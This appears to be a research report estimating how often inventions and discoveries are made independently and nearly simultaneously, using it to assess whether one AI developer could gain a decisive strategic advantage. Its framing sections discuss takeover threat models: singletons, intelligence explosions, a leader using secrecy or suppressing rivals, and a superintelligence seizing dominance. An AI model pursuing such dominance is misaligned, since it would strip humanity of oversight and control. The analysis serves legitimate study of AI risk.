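# How often near-simultaneous invention occurs, and what it implies for whether one AI developer could pull decisively ahead

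## The question and the argument behind it

Near-simultaneous invention happens when two or more people or teams independently make the same thing within a short time of each other. The telephone is the usual example. On 14 February 1876, the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell and, hours later, a notice from Elisha Gray describing the same kind of device. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) calls the episode a classic of simultaneous invention.

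*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that several American companies now openly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and that some actors in other countries are interested too. If one developer succeeded well before the rest, it might gain enough power to impose its will on everyone else. One reason to doubt this is that inventions may tend to have a second maker close behind the first, as the telephone did, and a developer with a close rival may be unable to dominate anybody. The strength of this argument depends on how often near-simultaneous invention occurs, how large the gap between first and second usually is, and whether a small gap would keep the first AI developer in check.

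### The terms

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) used the term *multiples* for discoveries that scientists make independently of one another. The term also fits inventions. Multiples can occur years apart, since Merton included cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats an earlier discovery. Any claim that an invention was near-simultaneous should therefore specify a time window, such as one month or two years.

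A *frontier developer* is a company or state project whose best AI models are at or near the most capable in existence. The *runner-up* is the team that reaches a given capability second, and the *lead* is the time it needs to match what the first team can do now. If a developer finishes a model in March and its nearest rival matches that model in September, the lead in March was six months, regardless of what the first developer built in between. Measuring leads in time makes them comparable across technologies as different as steam engines and language models, but we can't tell from the length of a lead alone how much stronger the leader is.

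Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, especially his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. An outcome is *unipolar* if one actor ends up dominant after takeoff, and *multipolar* if several actors of comparable power remain. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum from a single superintelligent system under one global authority to a diverse network of AI agents, people and hybrids, with arrangements such as a few governments running their own national AI projects in the middle. A world with three such governments would count as multipolar, though most people living in it might see little difference from a unipolar one.

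Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also separates domination from destruction, since an actor that can wreck the world cannot necessarily rule it, which may require being safe from every present and future attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds permanence, defining the advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. This difference matters for a lead of months, because a developer that could have its way for eight months and then lost its position would meet Bostrom's definition, read literally, but not the newer one.

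Bostrom's other term is *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. On this account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and the 2014 book makes that ability part of the definition. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices from day to day, or a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. A decisive lead in AI is only one of the routes he describes, so close rivalry between developers would at most block that route.

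Bostrom and Merton both write of "singletons" but mean unrelated things. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton used the word for discoveries "made only once in the history of science". For simplicity, this report calls Merton's kind a *single discovery* and uses "singleton" only in Bostrom's sense.

### Where the question comes from

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* is about whether a single AI project will get to dictate the future. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. According to her summary, a project gets a decisive strategic advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of other projects'. A faster takeoff widens this gap. The size of the gap also depends on how readily ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or confiscate its winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once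 one is far ahead.

Bostrom looked at some past technological races and found that the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. But he argues that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. He also distinguishes between who would get a decisive advantage and whether they would use it to form a singleton. He thinks a superintelligence in that position would be more likely to do so than a human group.

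Grace proposed further research on how large the gaps in development time are between modern software projects, and what determines their size. Engineers talk to each other and change employers, either of which might keep rivals close. Three months later, on 26 January 2015, the research group AI Impacts held a workshop on multipolar AI where much the same question came up. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which collects the suggestions made there, begins with what contemporary software development could teach about AI if AI software is similar to other software, including how far ahead the leading team tends to be, how often the lead changes hands, and whether a lead in one subsystem produces a lead overall. The list also includes a proposal to collect past records of "lumpiness" in AI, meaning variation in progress over time, because progress in large lumps would give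 a single project more chance of a substantial advantage.

### The argument in five premises

Bostrom's picture of a single winner drew early doubts. Grace remarked that few people believed one project would dictate the future, and her post included a dissent from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies typically spread too widely for a small group to gain such an advantage. Five years later, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued against a view that Kokotajlo had heard several times. In his paraphrase, progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, some rival will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions will form to offset the leader's edge. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds independent discovery to the reasoning. It suggests that winner-take-all assumptions may be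 wrong if several actors reach advanced AI within a fairly short time, or if spying, rediscovery or proliferation makes the technology impossible to monopolise.

With the history of invention as the starting point, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Important inventions usually have several independent makers.
2. The runner-up is usually close in time.
3. Advanced AI resembles those inventions.
4. A runner-up close in time is close in power.
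5. A rival close in power prevents domination.

Therefore a unipolar outcome is unlikely.

The argument needs all five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A multipolar outcome could come about even if a premise were false, so this figure is not its probability. For instance, the leader might sell its product to everybody. Grace notes that an AI could be worth more than the rest of humanity's combined efforts without giving anyone a decisive advantage, provided that different parties controlled the copies.

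The word "usually" also limits what the argument can show. Takeoff would happen once, and a pattern with exceptions cannot guarantee that this case will follow it. The conclusion is compatible with a 10 per cent chance of one developer dominating the world, which would still be alarming.

### What would make the premises false

Merton argued that inventions have several makers because discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. A recent case in quantum cryptography met all these conditions. Scientific American reports that Ragavan and Sahai heard the same open question at an institute in Berkeley, pursued it separately with the same AI model, and nearly duplicated each other's work.

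But Merton held that the inevitability applies only in circumstances that are "still poorly identified", because the history of a multiple usually records the people who succeeded and leaves out how many others tried and failed. If the number of serious attempts falls far enough, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for some time. This is a concern for an invention that few organisations can afford to attempt. Premise 1 would be false if most important inventions had one maker and the famous pairs were a minority. It would also be weakened if the supposedly independent makers had learned from each other (Bell had known about Gray's related work since 1874). The premise must also count only people who actually made the invention. Merton held in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are multiples "in principle", but someone who would have made the invention eventually does not compete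 with the first inventor.

Even if an invention really had two inventors, they may not have finished close together. Premise 2 fails if the typical gap is many years, or if gaps look short only because the people who compile lists of multiples mainly notice the close cases. Some evidence is also missing, because a team that hears it has lost may drop the project, and then nobody can tell how far behind it was.

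Premise 3, that AI resembles earlier inventions, could fail because AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, whereas the telephone did not help anyone invent the next telephone. *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions compounding effects like this, which would turn a small initial lead into a much larger one. Secrecy might also widen a lead. Kokotajlo imagines a project that keeps its innovations secret while using everything that others publish. Such a project can pull away from its nearest competitor without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. England tried and failed to hoard its technology during the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo thinks entire economies leak far more than AI projects do.

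A related question is whether AI advances through a few large ideas or many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace quotes, spent nine years as an AI researcher and never saw the choice of a system's overall architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices. If that remains true, rivals can accumulate the same small ideas at roughly the same pace. But a team that found a single transformative idea would have an advantage until the others found it too.

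The analogy could also fail because AI rivals may be closer together than past inventors were. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catching up to the frontier is easier than pushing it forward, partly because followers can use their competitors' models. The runner-up would then be close because it had copied, and the record of independent invention would do little to explain the small gap.

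Premise 4 concerns how much power a lead in time gives, which depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year. A six-month lead then makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up. If capability doubles every month instead, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on something like the second situation. He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems drive their own improvement, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", since months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The premise would hold up better if progress stayed gradual, or if faster progress also shortened the lead, as it does where most new ideas are public and the runner-up can therefore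 cover the same ground more quickly too.

Finally, even a rival close in power has to be able and willing to resist. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up. A leader with a smaller edge might be tempted to try the same before the edge disappeared. Weaker rivals might band together, but Kokotajlo expects them to find sharing AI research harder than organising a trade embargo, because the research depends heavily on rare individuals talking face to face. Powers that rival each other can also still dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo says any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way, and a handful of advanced nations had already divided most of the world among themselves.

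A rival also may not need to be close behind in AI. *Against racing to AGI* describes a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. On that view, an AI lead would give a decisive advantage only if it were swift and very large, enough to undermine an adversary's nuclear deterrent. A country far behind in AI but with many nuclear missiles could then prevent domination, and the conclusion would hold even without evidence from the history of invention.

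## When two inventions count as the same and simultaneous

Anyone who counts near-simultaneous inventions has to decide whether two people made the same thing, whether they worked independently, and how close in time the inventions must be. Each decision can change the count a lot.

Two inventors may share only an idea, or both may build working devices or usable products. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and sorts rival efforts into descriptions of the same basic idea, serious attempts to make the thing, and successes or near-successes. A description counts only if it includes a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. A failed attempt counts if its approach was broadly right, like Wilhelm Ostwald's attempt to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts. More than half of the inventions had multiple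 efforts of some kind, but fewer than two in five had multiple successes or near-successes.

Independence matters because if the second inventor copied the first, we learn nothing about whether the invention would have happened anyway. Potter left out Peter Durand, who apparently just took out an English patent on Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Other cases are harder to judge. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, and nobody seems to know whether he used it. Potter generally accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent. He also didn't exclude inventors merely for knowing they had rivals, which seems right, since people can race each other without copying.

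Some inventions came close enough together to count as simultaneous under almost any time limit. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit, an electrical circuit in a single piece of silicon, within a few months of each other. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley calls the steamboat "a classic example of independent invention". But by Lemley's own account, Robert Fulton patented his steamboat decades after other claimants, so they count as a multiple only if the time limit is very long.

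The stricter standards are the relevant ones for whether a rival could keep the first developer in check, because the rival would soon need something that does the same job. Whether the rival copied it matters less.

### The classic lists

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of multiples in 1922. They tried to find as many cases as they could and found 148, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. In most cases, the inventions were made in the same decade. They thought the list "could be extended considerably", according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know them in advance, according to the summary on AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*.

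Many of the 148 are scientific discoveries. The Technium quotes Ogburn and Thomas on sunspots, which four people in four countries discovered in 1611, and on the conservation of energy, which four people formulated in 1847. But anyone with a telescope could see sunspots, while an inventor has to get something to work. The time window is also too wide for comparing AI developers. Two discoveries in the same decade may show that the time was ripe for an idea, but an AI developer several years behind the leader would hardly count as a close rival.

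Merton's 1961 list was longer, with 261 examples by Potter's count. His subject was scientific discovery, and his definition has no time limit. He later wrote that the facts were easy to find in scientists' diaries, letters, notebooks and biographies. Merton also thought the theory of multiples was itself a multiple, because a long line of people from Macaulay to Einstein had noticed the phenomenon. This is an imperfect example, since the later people could have read the earlier ones.

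### Single discoveries as multiples cut short

Merton also argued that the apparently single discoveries missing from such lists are really multiples. He thought other scientists were on their way to the same result, but gave up or changed direction when they heard that somebody had published first.

Part of Merton's evidence is that scientists worry about rivals, which I would expect mainly if rivals are common. They keep early work secret in case somebody overtakes them, and they publish prematurely to establish that they were first. He mentions an American information exchange that was partly meant to spare scientists the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had already done the work. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber also identified more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in questions of priority, although Freud's biographer claimed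 that they bored him. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this concern for priority among the more plausible arguments on Merton's side.

 But the worry shows only that scientists expect rivals in general, and a particular discovery may still have had none.

Lost work is better evidence. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and that other people made them again. News of his results could not have helped them or put them off.

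In its general form, Merton's claim is very hard to refute, because a discovery made twice counts as a multiple, and one made only once can be explained by saying that its publication stopped others from making it. Merton also set no deadline for the second discovery. He believed that even a genius's discoveries would eventually be made again, though it would take several lesser scientists to make them all. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once.

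A narrower claim could be tested, such as the claim that most important inventions would have had a second maker within five years. Historians could collect unpublished work, including results that nobody repeated, and measure how long other people took to reach the same result. They could also look for projects that teams abandoned when they heard that someone else had finished first.

The photocopier looks like a counterexample to the five-year version. According to Lemley, Chester Carlson invented electrostatic copying decades before anyone else developed a similar technology. Large companies were exploring silver halide photography and other chemical effects of light at the time, and Lemley knows of no evidence that anyone was close to Carlson's method. Merton could reply that Carlson's success discouraged others who would have tried, but there is little reason to believe this without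 evidence that such people existed.

### Five hard cases

Bell and Gray filed descriptions of a telephone on the same day. Bell submitted a full patent application, while Gray submitted a *caveat*, a notice that entitled an inventor to hear if anyone else tried to patent the same technology. Bell's telephone did not work until March 1876, after he had filed. The Patent Office invited Gray to make a full application, but he declined, according to IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016). Potter found it hard to say whether Gray had made a serious attempt at a telephone or had only described one. We therefore can't infer from the few hours between the filings how far apart the two men were in building a telephone that worked. It is also somewhat doubtful that they worked independently, given what Bell already knew about Gray's related work.

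The light bulb had more than twenty inventors if any incandescent bulb counts as the same invention, but a stricter standard might leave only Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel list 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. Many of these early bulbs worked but were impractical. According to IPBiz, Edison's key insight was to use a filament with high electrical resistance, which let the lamp run on a small current. His American competitors William Sawyer and Albon Man had a lamp without this feature. In an 1895 patent case, the US Supreme Court noted an admission that their lamp had never been a commercial success. Swan, in England, was a more serious rival. He and Edison both patented bulbs in 1880, and Edison later merged his English operations with Swan's.

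The two jet engines count more easily as the same invention. Lemley notes that Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, who worked with Max Hahn, used the same principles at roughly the same time. But who came first depends on the milestone. Whittle applied for a patent in 1930, years before von Ohain did. Von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939, about 21 months before Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941.

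When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it turned out that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar idea in 1926. Potter thinks Lilienfeld probably never built one, because the materials of the time made a working transistor almost impossible. There is little doubt that Bell Labs worked independently, since the earlier patent only came to light afterwards. Potter counts the case as a multiple description, which is reasonable if the question is whether someone else would have thought of the transistor. But the case is not evidence of close rivalry, because Lilienfeld had the idea 22 years earlier and probably never built a device.

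Charles Goodyear discovered how to vulcanise rubber, which makes it more durable, when a batch accidentally ended up on a stove. Thomas Hancock then developed his own process in England, but apparently only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working backwards from it, so Potter does not treat the two as independent. Lemley lists vulcanised rubber as a true single discovery. Hancock still had a working process soon enough to compete, which shows that a technology can have a close runner-up without being a multiple.

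### Lemley and his critics

Lemley's paper led to a public argument over these definitions. He claimed that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more independent teams invented "almost all of them" simultaneously or nearly so. He discussed 33 inventions and thought most of the exceptions, such as penicillin and vulcanised rubber, were accidents. If he was right, the usual justification for patents, that they reward inventions other people could not easily have made, would be weaker.

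John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied that Lemley had counted different inventions as one. They argued that whether two inventions are the same should be judged by their patent claims, which set out exactly what a patent covers. Lemley had written that other people were experimenting "along similar lines" to James Watt, the steam engine pioneer. Howells and Katznelson replied that a court had upheld Watt's patent despite earlier patents, so his invention must have been different. They regarded interferences, proceedings in which the US Patent Office decides which of two applicants invented something first, as the definitive evidence, and said statistics show that they are very rare.

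In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley objected that the two critics had examined only four of his 33 inventions and had agreed with his history of two of those. He said they had not challenged his accounts of the telegraph, the telephone or the computer, and had ignored Swan's light bulb. He added that patents in Watt's time did not have claims. In a rejoinder on IPWatchdog, Howells and Katznelson said Watt's patent contained numbered articles that served the same purpose, and denied agreeing with Lemley's history of the steam engine or the car. They accepted that invention is often sequential, but accused him of retreating from simultaneous invention to "sequential improvement", a phrase his paper had not used. They also said that a quotation in his section on Watt does not appear in the book he cited.

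Howells and Katznelson are right to criticize Lemley's headline claim. Several of his own examples are chains of improvements that inventors made at different times. The Wright brothers drew on decades of published work and added a way to control an aircraft by warping its wings and turning its rudder together. Glenn Curtiss built better aircraft later. The Wrights were therefore less solitary than the legend suggests, but this history doesn't show that anyone else made the same invention at nearly the same time. After going through these examples, Lemley says only that major inventions generally came from simultaneous invention, from incremental development by several people, or from both. This claim is much weaker, and it means that "sequential improvement" was less of a retreat than his critics thought. But a few pages later he returns to the strong claim, concluding that inventions are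 overwhelmingly improvements that several inventors made at roughly the same time. The abstract of *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* in the *Michigan Law Review* also kept the words "almost all".

Lemley is more convincing on patent claims. The legal scholar Lea Shaver, quoted by IPBiz, agrees with him about the light bulb and warns against treating claims and court opinions as reliable evidence of who did what. She argues that Edison shaped the story of his invention to prepare for lawsuits. Claims can also be far broader than the device behind them. Bell's covered any device that transmitted sounds using electrical undulations shaped like the vibrations in the air. The Wrights, who steered by warping the wings, successfully used their patent against Curtiss, who used movable flaps. If patent law can treat those two mechanisms as the same, it does not give the precise test of sameness that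 Howells and Katznelson want.

Interferences are a poor measure for a similar reason. They arise only if both inventors apply to the same patent office, so the count misses a rival who gave up early or filed only in another country. There may therefore be more close races than interferences.

The four disputed cases are probably weak evidence about the other 29. Howells and Katznelson argued that four failures out of four should destroy confidence in the rest, which would be a strong argument if they had drawn the four at random. If only eight of the 33 cases were badly flawed, a random draw of four would contain only flawed ones about once in 600 tries. But critics usually choose the cases they think are weakest, and nothing in the rejoinder suggests that these two did otherwise. The telephone and the integrated circuit still look like close races, whatever the problems with the steam engine.

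### What the lists cannot show

The "surveys" behind Lemley's claim include the lists by Ogburn and Thomas and by Merton. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* explains that these lists can't support the claim because their compilers looked for multiples and didn't try to survey all ideas. The lists show that multiples are possible, but not how common they are. Ogburn and Thomas found 148 cases, which would be about three-quarters of the total if there were 200 comparable discoveries, but about 1 per cent if there were 15,000.

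Lemley also cites research finding that 90 to 98 per cent of patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. These percentages have a proper denominator, but it is the number of lawsuits rather than inventions, and a patent that nobody else reinvents or copies is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The defendants may also have invented their versions many years after the patent holders did.

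## How often discoveries and inventions are made more than once

Other researchers have picked scientists, papers or inventions without regard to whether they had rivals, then counted how many did. The best estimates suggest that about 3 per cent of scientific projects lose to someone who independently gets the same result first. About 38 per cent of famous inventions had a second maker who succeeded or nearly did. Much of the difference comes from how loosely each study defines a rival, but some is probably real, because problems that look important attract more people.

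### Scientific papers

The oldest estimate comes from Warren Hagstrom's spring 1966 survey of 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, published in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, 63 per cent said that somebody else had beaten them to a discovery at least once, and 16 per cent more than once. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, and doubles that figure to about 2.5 per cent per project. This is compatible with the high rate per career, because someone who does 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once (1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64).

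Hagstrom relied on the scientists' own judgement of whether the other result was the same as theirs. Anyone who had not noticed an earlier paper with the same result would have answered no.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to upload a structure before publication, and the archive keeps it secret until release, usually two to six months later. They counted a race whenever a second team uploaded the same or a very similar structure before the first team's became public, so the second team had finished without seeing it.

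In one of these races, a team in Leiden collected its X-ray data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, did. But Irvine uploaded its structure a week before Leiden, and the archive released it two months before Leiden's. The Leiden scientists learned of Irvine's result while their own paper was under review, and wrote that it was essentially identical to theirs.

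Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or just under 5 per cent. The chance that a given project loses a race is lower, at 2.9 per cent, because every race also has a winner. Clancy, using an earlier version of the study, reports the 2.9 per cent as a share of proteins, but it is a chance per project. Losing teams still received much of the credit. The second paper got 21 per cent fewer citations than the first, a split of roughly 56 to 44.

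The 2.9 per cent figure probably underestimates how many projects had a serious rival. It leaves out the closest races, where the archive released both structures within two weeks. It also leaves out teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when the winner's came out. In a sample with the necessary dates, Hill and Stein found 1,778 such teams, compared with 979 that had already uploaded. If the ratio is similar in the rest of the archive, including them would raise the rate from about 3 per cent to about 8 per cent. But some of them used the winner's structure to finish their own, so this group's work is less clearly independent. Teams that gave up before uploading anything don't appear in the data.

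Scientists expect far more rivals than this. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that someone would beat them to publication when they had a finished, very promising project. The average answer was 27 per cent, while the actual rate in the most comparable cases was about 8 per cent. This weakens Merton's argument that scientists' worry about priority shows how common rivals are. Some of the gap may reflect rivals that can't be identified from the archive, such as a team that studies the same protein in another way, but much of the worry seems exaggerated.

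In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020), Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues looked for new ideas by looking for new words. They listed the technical terms that appeared in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then searched the papers from 2007 to 2011 for terms not on the list. Clancy reports that 3,488 of the new terms appeared again in at least one later year, and that 197 of these (5.6 per cent) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. This probably overstates the rate of simultaneous discovery, because one author could publish two papers with the same new term. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible, but this is a guess.

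A new word is also only a rough sign of a new idea. In evolutionary medicine, it usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field. Painter and colleagues checked citations and co-authorship and concluded that 19 of 22 simultaneous innovative papers were independent. But this check would miss two authors who borrowed a concept from the same well-known source.

The largest collection of multiples in science is the least useful for estimating how often they occur. Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, on the theory that such papers report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs. Many appeared back to back in the same journal issue, and Bikard explains on INSEAD Knowledge that journals do this to let authors share the credit. The pairs amount to about 0.04 per cent of PubMed's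 29.3 million papers, but most papers could never have qualified, because each needed at least five citations and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full. Clancy argues that the true rate must be well below 3 per cent if at least 1 in 100 papers could have qualified. This is slightly wrong, since 10,927 pairs out of 293,000 papers would be 3.7 per cent. Bikard's method also misses any race in which one team got nearly all the citations.

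The survey and the protein archive therefore give the most useful estimates, which roughly agree. Counts based on patents are even lower, though patent offices record rivals in an unusual way.

### Major inventions

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, on Brian Potter's site Construction Physics, reports a very different result. Potter started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is supposed to include only major, nonincremental inventions with a lasting effect on the world. He kept those from 1800 to 1970, because records of earlier efforts are less complete and historians may not yet have studied later ones. Of the roughly 190 inventions left, 105 (55 per cent) had more than one independent effort, and 72 (38 per cent) had more than one success or near-success.

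The larger figure also counts mere descriptions and failed attempts, and there could be a great many of these. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his. The electron microscope belongs in the smaller figure, because a team in Berlin invented one in 1931 and Reinhold Rüdenberg did so independently in 1932. Seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

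Some cases fit none of the categories well. Vasily Petrov discovered the electric arc before Humphry Davy, but doesn't seem to have tried to use it to make a lamp. Independence is even harder to judge, because anyone who secretly borrowed an idea had good reason not to record it. Samuel Morse apparently began work on his telegraph in 1832 without knowing about the electrical telegraphs that others had proposed or built since 1804, but this is difficult to prove. People have also accused Edison of stealing Louis Le Prince's work on motion pictures and having him killed, and Potter could not tell whether this was true. If the historians he relied on missed a lot of borrowing, his rates are too high.

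Fame could also push the rates up. Historians have studied the origins of the telephone far more closely than anyone has studied those of the average patent, so they are more likely to have found any rivals. On the other hand, a competitor who gave up quietly may have left no record, even in a well-studied case.

The rate of multiples did not change much between 1800 and 1970, although successful rivals may have become somewhat less common in the 20th century. It also varied little between types of invention. The electronic category, where Potter put digital computers and packet-switched networks, does not stand out from the mechanical or chemical ones. Each group has so few inventions that only a large difference would have shown up.

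Potter found no rival of any kind for 85 of the 190 inventions, which is hard to reconcile with Lemley's "almost all". The numbers also weaken the first premise of the argument about AI, that important inventions usually have several independent makers. The premise is true of this sample only if we count people who described the invention or failed to build it. If we count only people who succeeded or came close, multiples are a large minority. Potter set no time limit, so the share with a second maker soon after the first must be smaller than 38 per cent, unless the historical record is missing many rivals.

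### Why the rates differ

Even so, 38 per cent is about 13 times the rate at which protein projects lose races. Part of the gap is due to definitions. A protein race requires two teams to finish structures within a few months of each other, while two inventors can count as making the same invention even if they were years apart and one may not have quite succeeded. Including teams that were still working when the winner published raises the protein rate to around 8 per cent.

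Potter suspects that the rest has to do with importance. An important problem attracts many people, and they draw on the same materials and techniques, so their solutions tend to converge. When lamps kept causing fires in mines, for instance, several people came up with safety lamps. Something similar happens when a new possibility opens up. Once people began to understand electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals or produce light.

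The best evidence that important discoveries attract more races comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025). Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed the protein. Among 20,434 structures that nobody had solved before, about 7 per cent were in a race. The rate was below 6 per cent for the structures with the lowest predicted citations and above 10 per cent for those with the highest. It was also 3.3 percentage points higher for human proteins, which are more likely to have medical uses, than for proteins from other species.

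The predictions use only information available in advance, so the extra citations that a race might generate can't explain this pattern. The simpler comparisons don't rule out that explanation. Structures in a race averaged 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. Hagstrom found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have lost a discovery to someone else, even after allowing for how many papers they had written.

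In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results and estimate the chance that another team was working on something very similar. Those told that the project would probably end up in a top journal put the chance at 72 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent among those told it would go to a medium-impact journal. Both estimates look far too high compared with the archive, although a team working on something similar need not finish within months. The difference between them is more informative because participants were assigned a version at random. In a larger survey of several fields, researchers in every field expected more competition for the more promising project, but the effect was unusually large in structural biology. Hill and Stein point out that the effect depends on scientists agreeing about which projects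 are promising. This is easier with a list of unsolved proteins than in a field where people are looking for new questions.

The effect of importance among proteins is still less than a factor of two, far too small to explain the gap between 3 per cent and 38 per cent. There are two reasons to think the real effect is larger. First, the predictions explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how highly cited the papers became, and scientists choosing a project surely have information that the model lacks. Second, the telephone was far more important relative to the average patent than a promising protein is relative to the average protein. If the number of teams grows enough with importance, the Poisson model, a simple model of random discovery, can produce both rates. But nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to importance and how much to looser definitions.

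### Importance seen in advance

Scientists compete to make discoveries whose importance they can see beforehand. Clancy concludes that ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are most at risk of having a single discoverer. Few people work on them, so if one scientist gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else makes the discovery.

Potter takes his results as weak evidence that this risk is small. Multiples are common in his list, which includes both inventions that people wanted at the time, like the safety lamp, and others whose value became clear only later, like electrical induction. But he hasn't separated the two groups, and the average could hide a large difference between them. If 60 per cent of the foreseen inventions had a second successful maker and only 16 per cent of the unforeseen ones did, a list with equal numbers of each would average 38 per cent.

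Advanced AI is a foreseen invention in that several companies openly aim to build it and expect it to be enormously valuable. On this evidence, it should have more rivals than a typical invention. There are two complications, though.

A discovery's importance makes duplication more likely only by attracting more teams, and cost can keep teams out. Replicating a typical protein structure costs around $120,000, according to estimates that Hill and Stein cite, so many laboratories can afford to enter a race. Far fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model, even if everyone agrees that it would be valuable.

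The other is that people can foresee the goal without foreseeing the way to reach it. The decisive step might be a training method that looks like a minor curiosity until somebody tries it at scale. Because its importance would be clear only afterward, a developer who stumbled on it might have no rival working on the same thing. If AI instead improves through many small steps that all developers are already looking for, the foreseen goal is a better guide to whether rivals are working on the same thing.

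### How long an idea would wait for a second discoverer

Clancy uses these rates of near-simultaneous discovery to estimate how long it would take somebody else to find an idea if its discoverer had dropped it. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that another team publishes the same idea in that time is 2 to 3 per cent. If that chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If projects take two years, the same risk is spread over a longer time and the probability rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. For an important idea with a 10 per cent chance each year, the probability is 12 per cent. Clancy infers that science and technology would still make their main advances without any one discoverer, but would miss many of the smaller ones.

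The rate of 2 to 3 per cent a year fits Hagstrom's survey better than the protein archive. Hill and Stein's 2.9 per cent covers only the months between upload and release. If that gap averages four months, the same risk over a whole year would be about 8 per cent, and the chance that a structure was still unsolved after 20 years would fall to about 17 per cent. Ordinary protein structures would then be nearly as unlikely to go undiscovered as Clancy's important ideas.

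This higher figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the risk is constant. Two teams often finish together because they started together, perhaps when a new technique made the problem solvable, and the risk may drop once both have finished. Clancy acknowledges that it could rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other questions.

An average rate also hides differences between ideas. If 10 per cent of ideas have a 21 per cent chance of rediscovery each year and the rest have a 1 per cent chance, the average is 3 per cent. After 20 years, about 99 per cent of the first group would have been rediscovered, but only about 18 per cent of the second.

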